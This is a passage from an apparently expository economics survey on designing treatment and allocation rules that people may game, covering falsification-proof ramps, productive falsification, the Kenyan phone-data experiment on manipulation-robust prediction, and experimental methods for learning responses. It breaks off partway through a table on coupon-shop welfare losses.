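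The proof turns any rule into one that has the same results but gives people no reason to lie. Suppose people with natural covariate $x$ respond to a rule $\pi$ by sending the report $r(x)$. The planner can instead ask for $x$ and promise a treatment probability of $\pi(r(x))$, in effect sending each person's best report for them. Someone who falsely claimed $x'$ would get $\pi(r(x'))$, and would gain nothing by it, because they could already have sent $r(x')$ under the old rule and were no better off doing so.

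This proves that honesty is one stable outcome of the new rule, but the rule may have others. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) shows that the revelation principle holds in every setting only if the planner assumes people will settle on whichever stable outcome the planner likes best.

### Why the principle fails when lies have a price

To get the treatment probability of people at $x'$, a person had to show $r(x')$ under the old rule but only has to show $x'$ under the new one, which may be easier.

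The university that set its bar at 52 to admit everyone with a natural score of at least 50 has this problem. If it lowered the bar to 50 to spare applicants at 50 and 51 the trouble of raising their scores, applicants at 48 and 49 would raise theirs and get in too.

*The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart, 2017) gives an example in which no rule both removes the reason to manipulate and makes the right decisions. A buyer wants to accept crates of fresh or decent produce and reject rotten ones, but can judge them only by their appearance. A sale is worth 20 to the seller. With dyes and scents, the seller can make rotten produce look decent for 10, decent produce look fresh for 10, or rotten produce look fresh for 30. If the buyer accepts crates that look decent, the seller will spend 10 to sell a rotten one. If the buyer accepts only crates that look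 fresh, the seller will disguise decent crates but not rotten ones, because disguising a rotten crate costs more than the sale is worth. The buyer then gets all the fresh and decent crates and no rotten ones, but only because the seller disguises the decent ones.

Kephart and a journal article of the same title by Kephart and Conitzer (2021) also give conditions under which the principle still holds. If the planner can pay people, it's enough that a direct lie never costs more than the same lie told in two steps. The produce example violates this because the direct lie costs 30 and the two steps cost 20. Without payments, the condition is much stricter. If people at 50 can show a 52, then it must cost people at 49 at least as much to show a 50 as to show a 52. This fails for any score that costs more to move further.

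*Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) studies the extreme case in which some false reports are costless and others are impossible. The revelation principle still holds in this case if, whenever person A can imitate B and B can imitate C, A can also imitate C.

When the principle fails, the planner has to consider both every rule and every pattern of lies people might tell in response. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that finding the best rule is then NP-hard, even if there are only two possible decisions and everyone has the same preferences. No known method is fast on all large problems of this kind, so a planner may settle for an honest rule partly because it's easier to find.

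### From a step to a ramp

If $c(x'|x)$ is the cost of showing $x'$ instead of $x$, as a share of the private value of the treatment, a falsification-proof rule must satisfy

$$\pi(x')-\pi(x)\le c(x'|x).$$

A cutoff rule gives people a reason to manipulate, because those just below the cutoff can get the treatment with a tiny change. If the cost of manipulation is proportional to the distance moved, removing that reason requires that the probability of treatment rise no faster than the cost, so it must increase gradually rather than jump at the cutoff. In *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026) work out the best rules of this kind when the planner can't use payments.

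In the earlier example, treatment effects are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Suppose the covariate $x$ is the person's own effect and moving it by $d$ costs $2d$, so nobody would move it by more than 0.5. The best falsification-proof rule then treats nobody with $x$ below −0.25, everybody with $x$ above 0.25, and people in between with probability $0.5+2x$.

Pairing people with opposite effects shows why no honest rule can do better. Compared with treating no one, the average gain is

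$$\frac12\int_0^1 x\,\big(\pi(x)-\pi(-x)\big)\,dx.$$

The gap $\pi(x)-\pi(-x)$ can't be more than 1, and it can't be more than $4x$, the cost of moving from $-x$ to $x$. The ramp reaches the lower of these two limits for every pair. Its loss compared with perfect targeting is

$$\frac12\int_0^{0.25}x\,(1-4x)\,dx\approx0.005$$

per person, or about 2 percent of the possible gain of 0.25. When effects aren't symmetric around zero, the best ramp is usually the one on which the average effect is zero. Sliding the ramp sideways changes everyone's probability on it by the same amount, so the planner gains from sliding it until that average is zero.

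The planner could instead raise the cutoff to 0.5. This loses no treatment gain, but applicants then spend 0.125 of the private value of the treatment on manipulation, averaged over the whole population. (The earlier figure of 1/12 was for costs that rise with the square of the distance.)

The 0.005 is a loss of treatment effect and the 0.125 is a loss of private value, so comparing them requires a judgment about how much applicants' costs matter. The ramp is better if a unit of private value counts for more than 1/24 of a unit of treatment effect.

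Applicants have no reason to prefer the raised cutoff to the ramp. Someone with an effect of 0.1 would incur a cost of 0.8 to reach the cutoff, for a net gain of 0.2. On the ramp, the same person has a 70 percent chance of treatment at no cost. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that no applicant does worse under the best falsification-proof rule than under the most accurate rule, if the cost rises in proportion to distance or more slowly.

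On this ramp, the benefit of any small manipulation exactly equals its cost, so honesty is optimal but no better than manipulating slightly. A cautious planner could make the ramp 10 percent wider so that honesty is strictly better, which would raise the loss from 0.0052 to 0.0063.

### How the cost rises with distance

A rule that removes the reason to manipulate can respond much less to the data if small moves cost almost nothing. In Bong's model, the cost rises with the square of the distance, so if a move of 0.5 costs the full value of the treatment, a move of 0.05 costs only 1 percent of it. The probability of treatment can then rise by at most 1 percentage point over each distance of 0.05, or 10 points over a distance of 0.5. But people can also make moves of 0.005, which cost 0.01 percent of the treatment's value, and these limit the total rise over 0.5 to 1 point. Even smaller moves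 lower the limit further, so the only falsification-proof rule gives everyone the same probability of treatment.

In the example, the average effect is zero, so a flat rule achieves no gain, while the raised cutoff still achieves the full gain. An agency that faced such costs and insisted on honesty would give up all of its targeting.

In the opposite case, manipulation has high initial costs. Perez-Richet and Skreta's example is software that cheats on emissions tests and becomes cheaper to deploy after the initial investment. Small manipulations are then relatively expensive, so the probability of treatment can rise steeply near the line between people who should and shouldn't get the treatment, and the best rule that removes the reason to manipulate is S-shaped.

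For example, suppose a move of $d$ costs $\sqrt{2d}$, so that a move of 0.125 already costs half as much as a move of 0.5. The best honest rule now loses only 0.003, while under the raised cutoff people incur an average cost of 0.167 instead of 0.125. Both changes favour honesty, so whether a planner should insist on an honest rule depends heavily on the cost of the first small step of manipulation, which can't be inferred from the furthest distance people would move.

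### When the most accurate rule needs manipulation

The raised cutoff belongs to a more general class of rules. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) look for the test that leads to the most accurate decisions, regardless of the costs to the people who take it. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to approve only vehicles that meet an emissions standard, while manufacturers want approval for all their vehicles. They assume that one large falsification never costs more than covering the same distance in smaller steps.

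The best test sets a stricter standard than the one the regulator cares about. Manufacturers then manipulate the test to pass vehicles that comply but fall short of the stricter standard, but find it too expensive to do so for vehicles that don't comply. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this *productive falsification* and prove that every optimal test induces it.

If the cost of manipulation is low, even the highest possible standard may not keep out everyone with a negative effect. Suppose that in the example people would move by up to 1.25, at a cost of 0.8 per unit, but the highest possible value is 1. With the standard at 1, people with effects down to −0.25 would still find it worthwhile to move there. The planner can stop them by giving them a small chance of treatment if they stay where they are. Someone with an effect of −0.1 would gain 0.12 by moving to 1, so the planner gives this person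 a 12 percent chance of treatment without the move. Everyone with a positive effect moves to 1 and gets the treatment for certain.

The next table compares the most accurate rule with the best falsification-proof ramp. The last two columns are in units of private value, and all figures are averages over the whole population:

| Furthest anyone would move | Rule | Lost treatment gain | Manipulation cost | Applicants' net gain |
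|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Honest ramp | 0.005 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | Most accurate | 0 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 1.25 | Honest ramp | 0.033 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1.25 | Most accurate | 0.001 | 0.200 | 0.313 |

The share of the possible gain lost by removing the reason to manipulate rises from 2 to about 13 percent as manipulation becomes less costly. The cost of accurate assignment falls on the people whom the treatment would help. In the last row, someone with an effect just above zero bears a cost equal to 80 percent of the treatment's value, while people with negative effects bear none.

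If the average effect is clearly negative and manipulation costs very little, the planner also has to make treatment uncertain for people who reach the standard. Otherwise the rule would have to give a small chance of treatment to too many people who shouldn't get it. As the cost of manipulation falls to zero, the test stops providing any information, as with costless reports.

Making manipulation harder never hurts the planner, but it can hurt applicants. In the example, if the furthest distance anyone would move falls from 1.25 to 1, applicants' average net gain falls from 0.313 to 0.25. The planner no longer has to give people with negative effects a chance of treatment, and people with positive effects find it harder to reach the same standard. If the distance falls further, to 0.5, the planner can lower the standard, and the average net gain rises to 0.375.

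Perez-Richet and Skreta's 2026 paper compares the two kinds of rule when manipulation costs rise more slowly than distance. In one example, removing the reason to manipulate lowers the planner's gain by 6.25 percent and raises applicants' net gain by 144 percent. With costs that level off faster, the figures are 4.4 and 209 percent. These are the most favourable points in the paper's examples, but applicants' percentage gain exceeds the planner's percentage loss at every cost level the paper plots.

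### People who can't manipulate

A falsification-proof rule can help most when some people can manipulate their data more easily than others and the planner can't tell who they are. The rule only has to deter the people with the lowest manipulation costs, because everyone else has even less reason to manipulate.

Suppose that costs in Bong's two groups, whose members would move by at most 0.90 and 0.35, are instead proportional to distance. A ramp of width $w$ loses $w^2/48$ per person. A ramp 0.90 wide gives neither group a reason to manipulate and loses 0.017 per person in each. When the groups are equally large, the best single cutoff loses 0.019 per person in each, so the ramp is more accurate even before counting the cost of manipulation. When 80 percent of people have low costs, the best cutoff loses only 0.012 per person on average but 0.048 in the high-cost group, while the ramp still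 loses 0.017 in both groups.

This only works if manipulation is costly enough for everyone. If even a few people can manipulate at almost no cost, the only falsification-proof rules may be ones that ignore the data. In Munro's coupon shop, some always-buyers would wait for even a small chance of a coupon, so a falsification-proof rule has to ignore the cart. The best such rule earns 5 dollars per customer, compared with 5.70 for the best lottery.

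### Adding free reports to costly data

Planners often have both kinds of information. A school-choice form, for example, asks for an address, which is easy to misstate, and for proof of it, which is harder to fake. In *Score-based mechanisms*, Perez-Richet and Skreta treat the statement as a report and the proof as an action the planner can observe. This restores Myerson's version of the revelation principle, so the planner can ask everyone for an honest report and then tell each person which score, possibly a false one, to submit.

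For a yes-or-no treatment that everyone wants, free reports usually add nothing to the scores. Suppose two people submit the same score but get different chances of treatment because of what they wrote on a form. The one with the lower chance would copy the other's answers, so the planner can drop the form and attach a single probability of treatment to each score. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove this for any rule that assigns each kind of person one score to submit. A planner who insists on natural scores can therefore ignore free reports.

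Free reports can help if the planner asks for scores at random. In one of the paper's examples, a college wants to admit low-scoring students only if they like football. Falsifying a high score costs as much as a place is worth. If the college uses only scores, the low-scoring football fans must all falsify to get in, so they gain nothing overall. The college can instead ask students whether they like football and admit all the low-scoring ones who say yes, but require a random three-quarters of them to submit a high score. Their average net gain is then a quarter of the value of a place. The other low-scoring students would gain as much by claiming to like football, so the college has to give them a one-in-four chance of admission for telling the truth. The scheme is worthwhile only if the college cares enough about what students spend on manipulation, and it's hard to imagine a real college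 telling applicants to submit false scores.

### Competing for a limited number of places

So far the planner could treat everyone who qualified, but in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (Li and Qiu, 2026), applicants compete for a fixed number of identical prizes. Raising a score costs everyone the same amount per point, and lowering it is free. The planner wants to give prizes to people with high natural scores, but also cares about applicants' welfare after the cost of manipulation.

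Li and Qiu prove that the best rule divides the range of natural scores into stretches of up to three kinds:

- In some stretches, ranking people by score gives them no reason to manipulate, because a slightly higher score would hardly improve their chances. The planner simply ranks them.
- In others, ranking would lead to manipulation, and the planner makes the chance of a prize rise slowly enough to prevent it.
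- In the rest, the planner ranks people and accepts the manipulation.

It's never optimal to randomise just enough to reduce manipulation without eliminating it.

In one example, two applicants compete for one prize worth 1. Natural scores lie between 0 and 1, with high scores more common, so an applicant with score $\theta$ has the higher score with probability $\theta^2$. Each unit of score costs 1 to add. Once $\theta$ is above 0.5, an applicant's chance of winning rises faster than the cost of adding to the score, so a rule that always gives the prize to the higher score leads everyone above 0.5 to manipulate.

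Suppose the planner limits the rise to the cost of manipulation, starting at 0.4. To give out the same number of prizes, it has to keep this limit up to about 0.69. Applicants in that range stop manipulating. Those above it still manipulate, but they need to spend less to stay ahead. Everyone above 0.5 gains 0.01, and nobody loses. Average spending on manipulation falls from 0.073 to 0.065 per applicant, while the winner's average natural score falls from 0.8 by less than 0.001. The best width for this range depends on how much weight the planner gives to applicants' welfare.

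In large programmes with many places, such as college admissions, the best rule randomises among people close to the cutoff. These people have the most reason to manipulate, and choosing the wrong one does little harm because their natural scores are similar. Li and Qiu cite a study of Turkish data by Krishna and colleagues, which found that allocating some college seats at random reduces stress among students.

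When thousands compete for a single prize, the best rule is almost a contest in which the highest score always wins. But the planner still gains from a lottery among the few top applicants, because they would otherwise spend heavily to beat one another. This gain doesn't vanish as the number of applicants grows.

A planner can therefore remove the reason to manipulate where doing so reduces accuracy only slightly, and accept manipulation elsewhere. Li and Qiu assume that all applicants face the same manipulation cost, and leave open whether randomising is still optimal when costs differ.

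### Trust and harm to others

Manipulation can also hurt people who aren't applying. Perez-Richet and Skreta describe a scandal in Germany, where organ donation fell by 20 to 40 percent after transplant providers were found to have manipulated the system for allocating livers. Any gain in accuracy from a different rule would have to be large to make up for losing a fifth of the organs. Perez-Richet and Skreta also cite evidence that dishonest behaviour spreads, and that Danish families who gamed school priorities got better places at the expense of others. The drop in German donations followed the discovery of hidden cheating, and people may not react the same way to a rule that openly expects applicants to improve their scores.

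Perez-Richet and Skreta let the planner give weight both to applicants' welfare and to harm to others, which they assume is proportional to the cost of manipulation. With enough weight on either, an honest rule is best, even compared with rules that induce manipulation. In the example with a ramp 0.5 wide, their condition guarantees this if the two weights add up to at least 0.5. The ramp is better than the raised cutoff at a weight of 1/24, but at weights between 1/24 and 0.5, a rule that induces a little manipulation may be better than either. If the weight is on applicants' welfare, the ramp also moves down, because the planner counts what the treatment is worth to the people who get it. Their proof requires costs that rise in proportion to distance or more slowly, so it doesn't cover cases where small moves cost almost nothing.

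As with other commitment rules, the planner is tempted to revise an honest rule once people have responded. The data on the ramp show whom the treatment would help, so the planner could gain 0.005 per person in that round by treating all of those people and nobody else. One remedy is to have a separate body see the scores, run the lottery and give the planner only a yes or a no for each applicant. In this example, the average treatment effect is positive among people with a yes and negative among those with a no, so the planner has no reason to overrule the result.

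## Learning how people will respond

A planner choosing a cutoff, a weight or a coupon probability has to know how far people would go to get the treatment and how it would affect those who went that far. The examples so far mostly took these facts as given, but in practice the planner has to learn them from data. An ordinary randomised trial, the usual source of evidence about treatments, doesn't provide them.

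### What an ordinary trial leaves out

Suppose the coupon shop gives a coupon to a random half of its customers. Waiting doesn't improve anyone's chances of getting one, so always-buyers check out immediately even if the shop publishes the design. Everyone shows their natural covariate, and the shop correctly estimates that the coupon's effect is 3.75 dollars for customers who wait and −5 dollars for those who don't.

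Suppose two shops differ only in how much their always-buyers dislike waiting. In the first, waiting costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10 dollars, and in the second, between 0 and 2 dollars. The two shops' trials produce the same data, apart from chance differences, but the best coupon probability is 0.75 in the first shop and 0.15 in the second. A larger trial wouldn't help tell the shops apart, because nobody in either trial had a reason to wait.

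The same gap undermines *off-policy evaluation*, which means estimating how a new rule would perform from data collected under a different one. Let $D_i$ be 1 if person $i$ got the treatment in the trial and 0 if not, and let $e$ be the probability of treatment in the trial. The standard estimate for a rule $\pi$ is

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_i\left(\frac{\pi(X_i)\,D_i\,Y_i}{e}+\frac{(1-\pi(X_i))(1-D_i)\,Y_i}{1-e}\right).$$

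This method reweights the people in the trial so that the share treated at each covariate value matches the new rule, but it leaves everyone at the covariate value they showed in the trial. For a guaranteed coupon, it predicts a profit of 6.875 dollars per customer, but the first shop would earn 5.625 dollars and the second 4.375.

The shop learns a little more if it randomises under an announced rule. If it tells customers that half of all waiting carts will get a coupon, a quarter of the first shop's always-buyers wait. Comparing waiting customers with and without a coupon then gives an effect of 2 dollars, which is correct for the people who respond to that rule. To learn how many more would wait if it raised the probability, the shop needs to see behaviour under more than one rule.

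### An experiment with Kenyan phone users

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) describe an experiment that measured people's responses, used the measurements to build a rure, and then tested the rule. The study appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2026 (volume 116, issue 9), according to EconPapers.

The setting resembles digital credit, in which an app uses data on how applicants use their phones to decide how much to lend them. By one estimate, 27 percent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. Borrowers have reason to work out which phone habits lead to larger loans. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg story about a fraudster who spent months using 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rule, then took 30,000 dollars in a day and disappeared.

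Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they paid people for appearing to have a certain characteristic, such as a high income. Working with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, they enrolled 1,557 adults with smartphones. Their app recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use and set each participant a randomly chosen challenge each week:

- In control weeks, participants got a fixed payment whatever they did.
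- In simple challenges, they earned a set amount for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call.
- In complex challenges, they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they were high earners.

Control weeks and simple challenges supplied the data for building the rules. The complex challenges, in the last weeks of the study, tested them.

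### From random rewards to a rule

The model is the many-covariate version of the scholarship example. Person $i$ has natural behaviour $x_i^0$, a list that might include 20 calls and 50 texts a week. The rule attaches a reward to each behaviour, and $\beta$ is the list of rewards. If the cost of changing behaviour rises with the square of the change, the person shows

$$x_i(\beta)=x_i^0+C_i^{-1}\beta,$$

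where $C_i$ holds the person's costs. With a single behaviour of cost $c$, a reward of $\beta$ per action brings $\beta/c$ extra actions.

The researchers drew each reward at random from six levels, two of which were penalties. Without randomisation, they couldn't have told people who sent more texts because of the reward from people who would have sent more anyway. They then built the rule in four steps:

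1. They estimated each person's natural behaviour from control weeks.
2. They estimated the cost of each behaviour from how much more of it people did at higher rewards.
3. They estimated how much people differed in their responses.
4. They chose the weights that minimise the expected squared error once people have responded:

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\;E\Big[\big(y_i-\alpha-\beta'(x_i^0+C_i^{-1}\beta)\big)^2\Big].$$

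Here $y_i$ is the payment the person should receive given their true characteristic. Björkegren and colleagues call the result a *strategy-robust* rule. They compared it with an ordinary Lasso, which leaves out the term $C_i^{-1}\beta$ and so treats behaviour as fixed. They limited both to three behaviours so that participants could understand the rules.

The estimated costs differ enormously between behaviours. The last column below shows what the model implies for a typical person who earns one cent per action:

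| Behaviour | Estimated cost $c$ | Extra actions per week |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who send a text | 6.04 | 0.2 |

People can change how many calls they make more easily than how many they receive, because receiving a call requires someone else to act. Texts show hardly any such difference. At the high end of the estimates, changing the average length of a call has an estimated cost of about 3 million per second. People can easily make an extra call, but they would have to change all their calls to move the average.

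The individual estimates are imprecise. In a regression on 7,966 person-weeks, a reward of one cent per text led to 24.5 extra texts (standard error 16.1), and one cent per person called during working hours led to 0.50 extra people called (standard error 0.28). None of the five responses the researchers report is as large as twice its standard error, although a joint test clearly rejects the hypothesis that people ignored the rewards. Rewards for one behaviour could also change another. Participants who earned money for missed incoming calls sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. But about 95 percent of these cross-effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the researchers left all cross-effects out of the rule.

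Participants who rated their technical skills as advanced found manipulation about 9 percent easier than the rest. Observable traits like this one left most of the variation between people unexplained. A person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as a person at the 10th.

For income, the robust rule differs from the Lasso mainly in how it treats texts:

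| Behaviour | Lasso, cents per action | Robust, cents per action |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0 | −0.121 |

High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls but cuts the weight on sent texts by almost three-quarters and moves some of it to evening texts, which cost somewhat more to change.

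### What happened when people knew the rule

In the complex challenges, the researchers randomly decided which rule each participant faced and whether to disclose it. Participants with a disclosed rule saw the payment formula in plain words and could move sliders to see how much different behaviour would earn. The others learned only which characteristic would earn a reward.

The errors below are in dollars, with standard errors in brackets. They measure how far payments were from what people's true characteristics called for, pooled over income, intelligence, marital status and several other characteristics:

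| | Lasso | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, no manipulation | 3.66 (0.02) | 3.74 (0.02) |
| Rule not disclosed | 3.78 (0.08) | 3.71 (0.07) |
| Rule disclosed | 4.64 (0.17) | 4.13 (0.13) |

The robust rule loses a little accuracy when nobody manipulates, but gains more than that when people know the rule. Its advantage under disclosure is 0.51 dollars, or 11 percent. If the rules were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time. The comparison uses 2,544 person-weeks under disclosed rules, split almost equally between the two rules, and 1,344 under undisclosed ones. For income alone, the comparison under disclosure has only 164 person-weeks, and the difference of 0.19 dollars could easily be due to chance.

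Disclosure raised the Lasso's error by 23 percent, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. For the robust rule, the researchers report an increase of 9.3 percent, with a standard error of 4.2 points. Both increases are relative to the undisclosed Lasso's error, so the second combines the effects of disclosing the rule and switching to the robust one. Disclosure raised the robust rule's error by about 11 percent relative to its own undisclosed error. The researchers estimate that switching removes 59 percent of that 23 percent increase, but with a standard error of 18.7 points, the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all of it.

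Participants responded to being told the formula. Across all the rules, 75 percent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction when participants knew the formula, compared with 39 percent when they didn't. Many of the individual estimates were too noisy to be statistically significant.

The model was better at choosing a good rule than at predicting the error of a poor one. It predicted an error of 7.78 dollars for the disclosed Lasso, but the actual error was 4.64. For the disclosed robust rule, it predicted 4.02, close to the actual 4.13. The researchers suggest that their method works by avoiding rules that encourage heavy manipulation, which doesn't require exact cost estimates.

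Without the unexplained differences in gaming ability, the model ranked the disclosed rules no better than one that assumed no manipulation. This fits the theory that manipulation makes the data less informative when some people are better at gaming than others.

### How far the Kenyan results go

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) picked characteristics partly because the two methods gave sufficiently different rules for them, according to the appendix to the final version of *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. The robust method's 11 percent advantage is therefore probably larger than it would be for characteristics picked at random.

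The researchers also deployed flawed rules, because they stopped estimating costs at a solution that wasn't the best available and, for most of the test period, miscalculated the spread of gaming ability. They calculate that the median deployed rule achieved 90 percent of the improvement expected from the corrected one, so these errors probably made the robust method look slightly worse than it is.

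Some participants had already practised in the simple challenges, which might have made them unusually good at gaming the complex ones. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only people who had never earned rewards for the behaviours in the rule they faced. Under disclosure, the robust rule was still more accurate, with an error of 4.11 dollars against 4.68 for the Lasso. But here the Lasso did worse when undisclosed (5.12, with a standard error of 0.45) than when disclosed. The ranking of the two rules under disclosure is therefore better supported than the estimate that disclosure worsens performance by 23 percent.

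A more basic limitation is that phone behaviour explained less than 3 percent of the variation in income or intelligence, the characteristics of most interest. The researchers set the right payment at 1,000 shillings for a person whose intelligence score was above the median and nothing for anyone else. Paying everyone 500 shillings would give an error of exactly 5 dollars, and nobody would have a reason to manipulate their data. The final robust rule has a predicted error of 4.975 dollars under disclosure. The experiment is good evidence that accounting for manipulation improves a rule, but it doesn't establish that a rule based on these data is worth having.

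The study also doesn't show how people would respond over years, or if the reward were a loan large enough to start a business. Each complex challenge lasted a week and paid at most about 10 dollars. Payments rose smoothly with behaviour, without a cutoff, and participants weren't competing for a limited number of places. The participants had volunteered, and the analysis includes only weeks in which they accepted the challenge and uploaded their data.

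### Estimating costs with less data

Experiments that randomly reward dozens of behaviours take months and cost money, so the researchers tried asking people instead. They described the study to 158 online workers and 13 experts and asked how much a typical Kenyan would change each behaviour for a given reward. The answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the experimental estimates. Respondents put the cost of an extra text at 3.8, about a hundred times the experimental figure. But one respondent spotted a loophole that designers of phone-based rules should consider, which is that two friends can leave a line open all day if calls earn money by the second.

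Even these poor guesses were useful for income, where a robust rule built on the survey costs achieved about 80 percent of the improvement predicted for one built on the experimental costs. It helped simply because it reduced the weight on texts. For intelligence, the survey-based rule made practically no difference. These results come from simulations with the estimated model because nobody faced the survey-based rules.

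Simulations with the same model also cover the usual alternatives. Retraining the Lasso on each round of manipulated data brought it close to the robust rule after about four rounds, but further rounds made it worse. When predicting intelligence, it ended up less accurate than before any retraining. Dropping the behaviours that are easiest to manipulate made rules less vulnerable but discarded useful information, and sometimes left the Lasso with no behaviours predictive enough to include.

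A lender may see each applicant only once, so it can't first observe several weeks of natural behaviour. The appendix adapts the estimator to this case by comparing different people who face different random rewards. To test it, the researchers repeatedly kept one random incentivised week per person and averaged the results. The averaged costs had a correlation of 0.9987 with the full estimates. But averaging over many draws uses most of the data that each draw leaves out. The estimated effect of technical skills varied widely between draws, so a planner with only one such sample should expect much less precision.

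If a rule is already in use, the planner never sees natural behaviour and has to work it out by subtracting the manipulation that the model predicts. Random changes to the existing rule can still identify the costs of manipulation, but the results then depend more on the model being right. The assumption that these costs rise with the square of the manipulation passed a rough check in Kenya, where responses rose roughly in proportion to rewards, although people seemed to react less to penalties.

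### Trying out whole rules

The Kenyan method requires knowing the right decision $y_i$ for each person in a sample. A researcher can find out someone's income and work out the payment they should get, but nobody can observe one person's treatment effect. To adapt the method, a planner would have to estimate how treatment effects vary with both natural covariates and manipulation costs.

Munro avoids this by experimenting with whole rules and measuring only the average outcome. The method is Bayesian optimisation, a way of finding the highest point of an unknown curve when each measurement is expensive. For the coupon shop it would go like this:

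1. Announce a coupon probability to a batch of customers and give them time to respond.
2. Record the average profit, including sales to customers who get no coupon.
3. Fit a curve to the results so far, with a margin of error that is wide where the shop has tried few probabilities.
4. Choose the next probability where the curve is high, or where it is uncertain enough that the true profit might be high.
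5. Repeat, narrowing in on the best probability.

If waiting costs run up to 10 dollars, the shop earns 5.00, 5.625 and 5.625 dollars at probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1. It would next try probabilities between 0.5 and 1 and find the best one, 0.75. It doesn't need to know what waiting costs or which customers are always-buyers.

The method assumes that small changes in the rule have small effects on the average outcome, that each batch of customers resembles the last, and that customers know the rule they face. If customers haven't yet heard about a guaranteed coupon, it will appear to earn 6.875 dollars, and the shop will choose it because of that misleading figure.

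Average outcomes are also noisy. Individual purchases in this example bring in 0, 5 or 10 dollars, so the shop would need about 30,000 customers under each rule to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 8-cent difference between probabilities of 0.75 and 1. Missing that difference would cost the shop little, at most 8 cents per customer on average. About 620 customers under each rule would be enough to show that 0.75 beats giving no coupons.

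The number of rules to search grows quickly as the planner adds covariates. With ten possible covariate values and three candidate probabilities for each, there are 59,049 rules. Bayesian optimisation avoids trying them all, but it requires stronger assumptions about how results for one rule carry over to another. The planner can also shorten the search by considering only a simple family of rules, such as Munro's S-shaped curves, but the best rule may lie outside that family.

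### Small changes around an equilibrium

A planner can vary the current rule slightly and see which direction is better, rather than compare very different rules. Suppose the coupon shop uses a probability of 0.5. It tells a random half of its customers that their probability is 0.4 and the other half that theirs is 0.6. The shop makes a profit of 5.55 dollars per customer on the first half and 5.675 dollars on the second. The slope of profit is therefore 0.625 dollars per unit of probability, which already includes the effect of the extra always-buyers who wait. The shop raises the probability and repeats the experiment until the slope is zero.

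Competition for a fixed number of places makes this harder, because an experiment on a few applicants doesn't move the admission threshold. Sahoo and Wager solve this by randomly varying both the weights and the threshold slightly from applicant to applicant. In simplified form, let $V$ be the average outcome and $A$ the share of applicants who clear the threshold, both after people have responded. Write $V_w$ and $A_w$ for the effects of a small change in the weights at a fixed threshold, and $V_s$ and $A_s$ for the effects of a higher threshold. Because the number of places is fixed, the threshold has to move until $A$ returns to its old level. The full effect of changing the weights is then

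$$V_w-V_s\,\frac{A_w}{A_s}.$$

Suppose that at a fixed threshold, a small increase in the weight on grades would add 0.30 months of later enrolment per applicant but put admissions over capacity by 2 percent of applicants. Raising the threshold by one point keeps out 1 percent of applicants and reduces later enrolment by 0.12 months per applicant. The threshold therefore has to rise by two points, which leaves a net gain of 0.06 months. If each point instead reduced enrolment by 0.16 months, the change would cause a net loss of 0.02 months, but a college that ignored the need to raise the threshold would still adopt it.

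This method doesn't need a formula for manipulation costs, but the college has to be close to equilibrium when it measures the effects. Applicants also have to know about their slightly different criteria and respond to them, which may be hard to arrange when the differences are so small. Larger differences are easier to notice and measure, but the college learns less from them about the slope at its current rule. For the coupon shop, detecting the slope at 0.5 with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 takes about 18,000 customers in each half, and using 0.45 and 0.55 would take roughly four times as many. A planner who follows slopes may also stop at a rule that is better than similar rules but worse than a very different one.

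*Practical Performative Policy Learning* (2024) also improves a rule step by step, but tries to use less data by looking for a simple pattern in how people respond. A lender's rule might have hundreds of parameters, while applicants can respond in only a few ways, such as paying down a card or opening another account. The lender then needs to learn how a rule changes the share of people who respond in each way, instead of how it changes every covariate separately. The method estimates these changes by fitting a classifier to batches of data collected under successive rules. It depends on the pattern staying the same, and could fail badly when a new rule leads people to invent a trick absent from earlier batches.

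### Controlling what people learn about a rule

A planner who discloses only part of a rule may find it easier to predict how people will respond. Suppose each person learns only their current chance of treatment and how that chance would change if their covariate moved slightly. If the treatment is worth 1 and moving by $d$ costs $\lambda d^2/2$, a person with natural covariate $x$ who expects the chance to keep changing at that rate moves to

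$$x+\frac{\pi'(x)}{\lambda},$$

where $\pi'(x)$ is the slope of the rule at $x$. The response depends on that one slope and not on the rest of the rule. A planner could therefore assign slopes at random in an experiment, as the Kenyan researchers did with rewards, and use the responses to predict behaviour under rules that nobody has tried. With treatment effects measured for the people who responded, this would repair off-policy evaluation for rules disclosed in the same limited way.

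But the prediction holds only while people know nothing else. A cutoff rule has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so someone just below the cutoff would learn that a small change makes no difference and would leave their covariate alone. If a neighbour then told them where the cutoff was, they would have good reason to change it enough to cross. Limited disclosure also conflicts with demands for transparency. Björkegren and colleagues point out that European data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, and a single slope might not satisfy that requirement.

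## The size of the welfare losses and who bears them

In the coupon example, perfect targeting earns the shop 1.875 dollars more per customer than giving no coupons. How much of this gain survives depends on what always-buyers lose by waiting:

| Always-buyers' waiting cost | Shop's rule for waiting carts | Profit per customer | Share of the gain that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, because nobody responds (natural data) | Guaranteed coupon | 6.875 | 100% |
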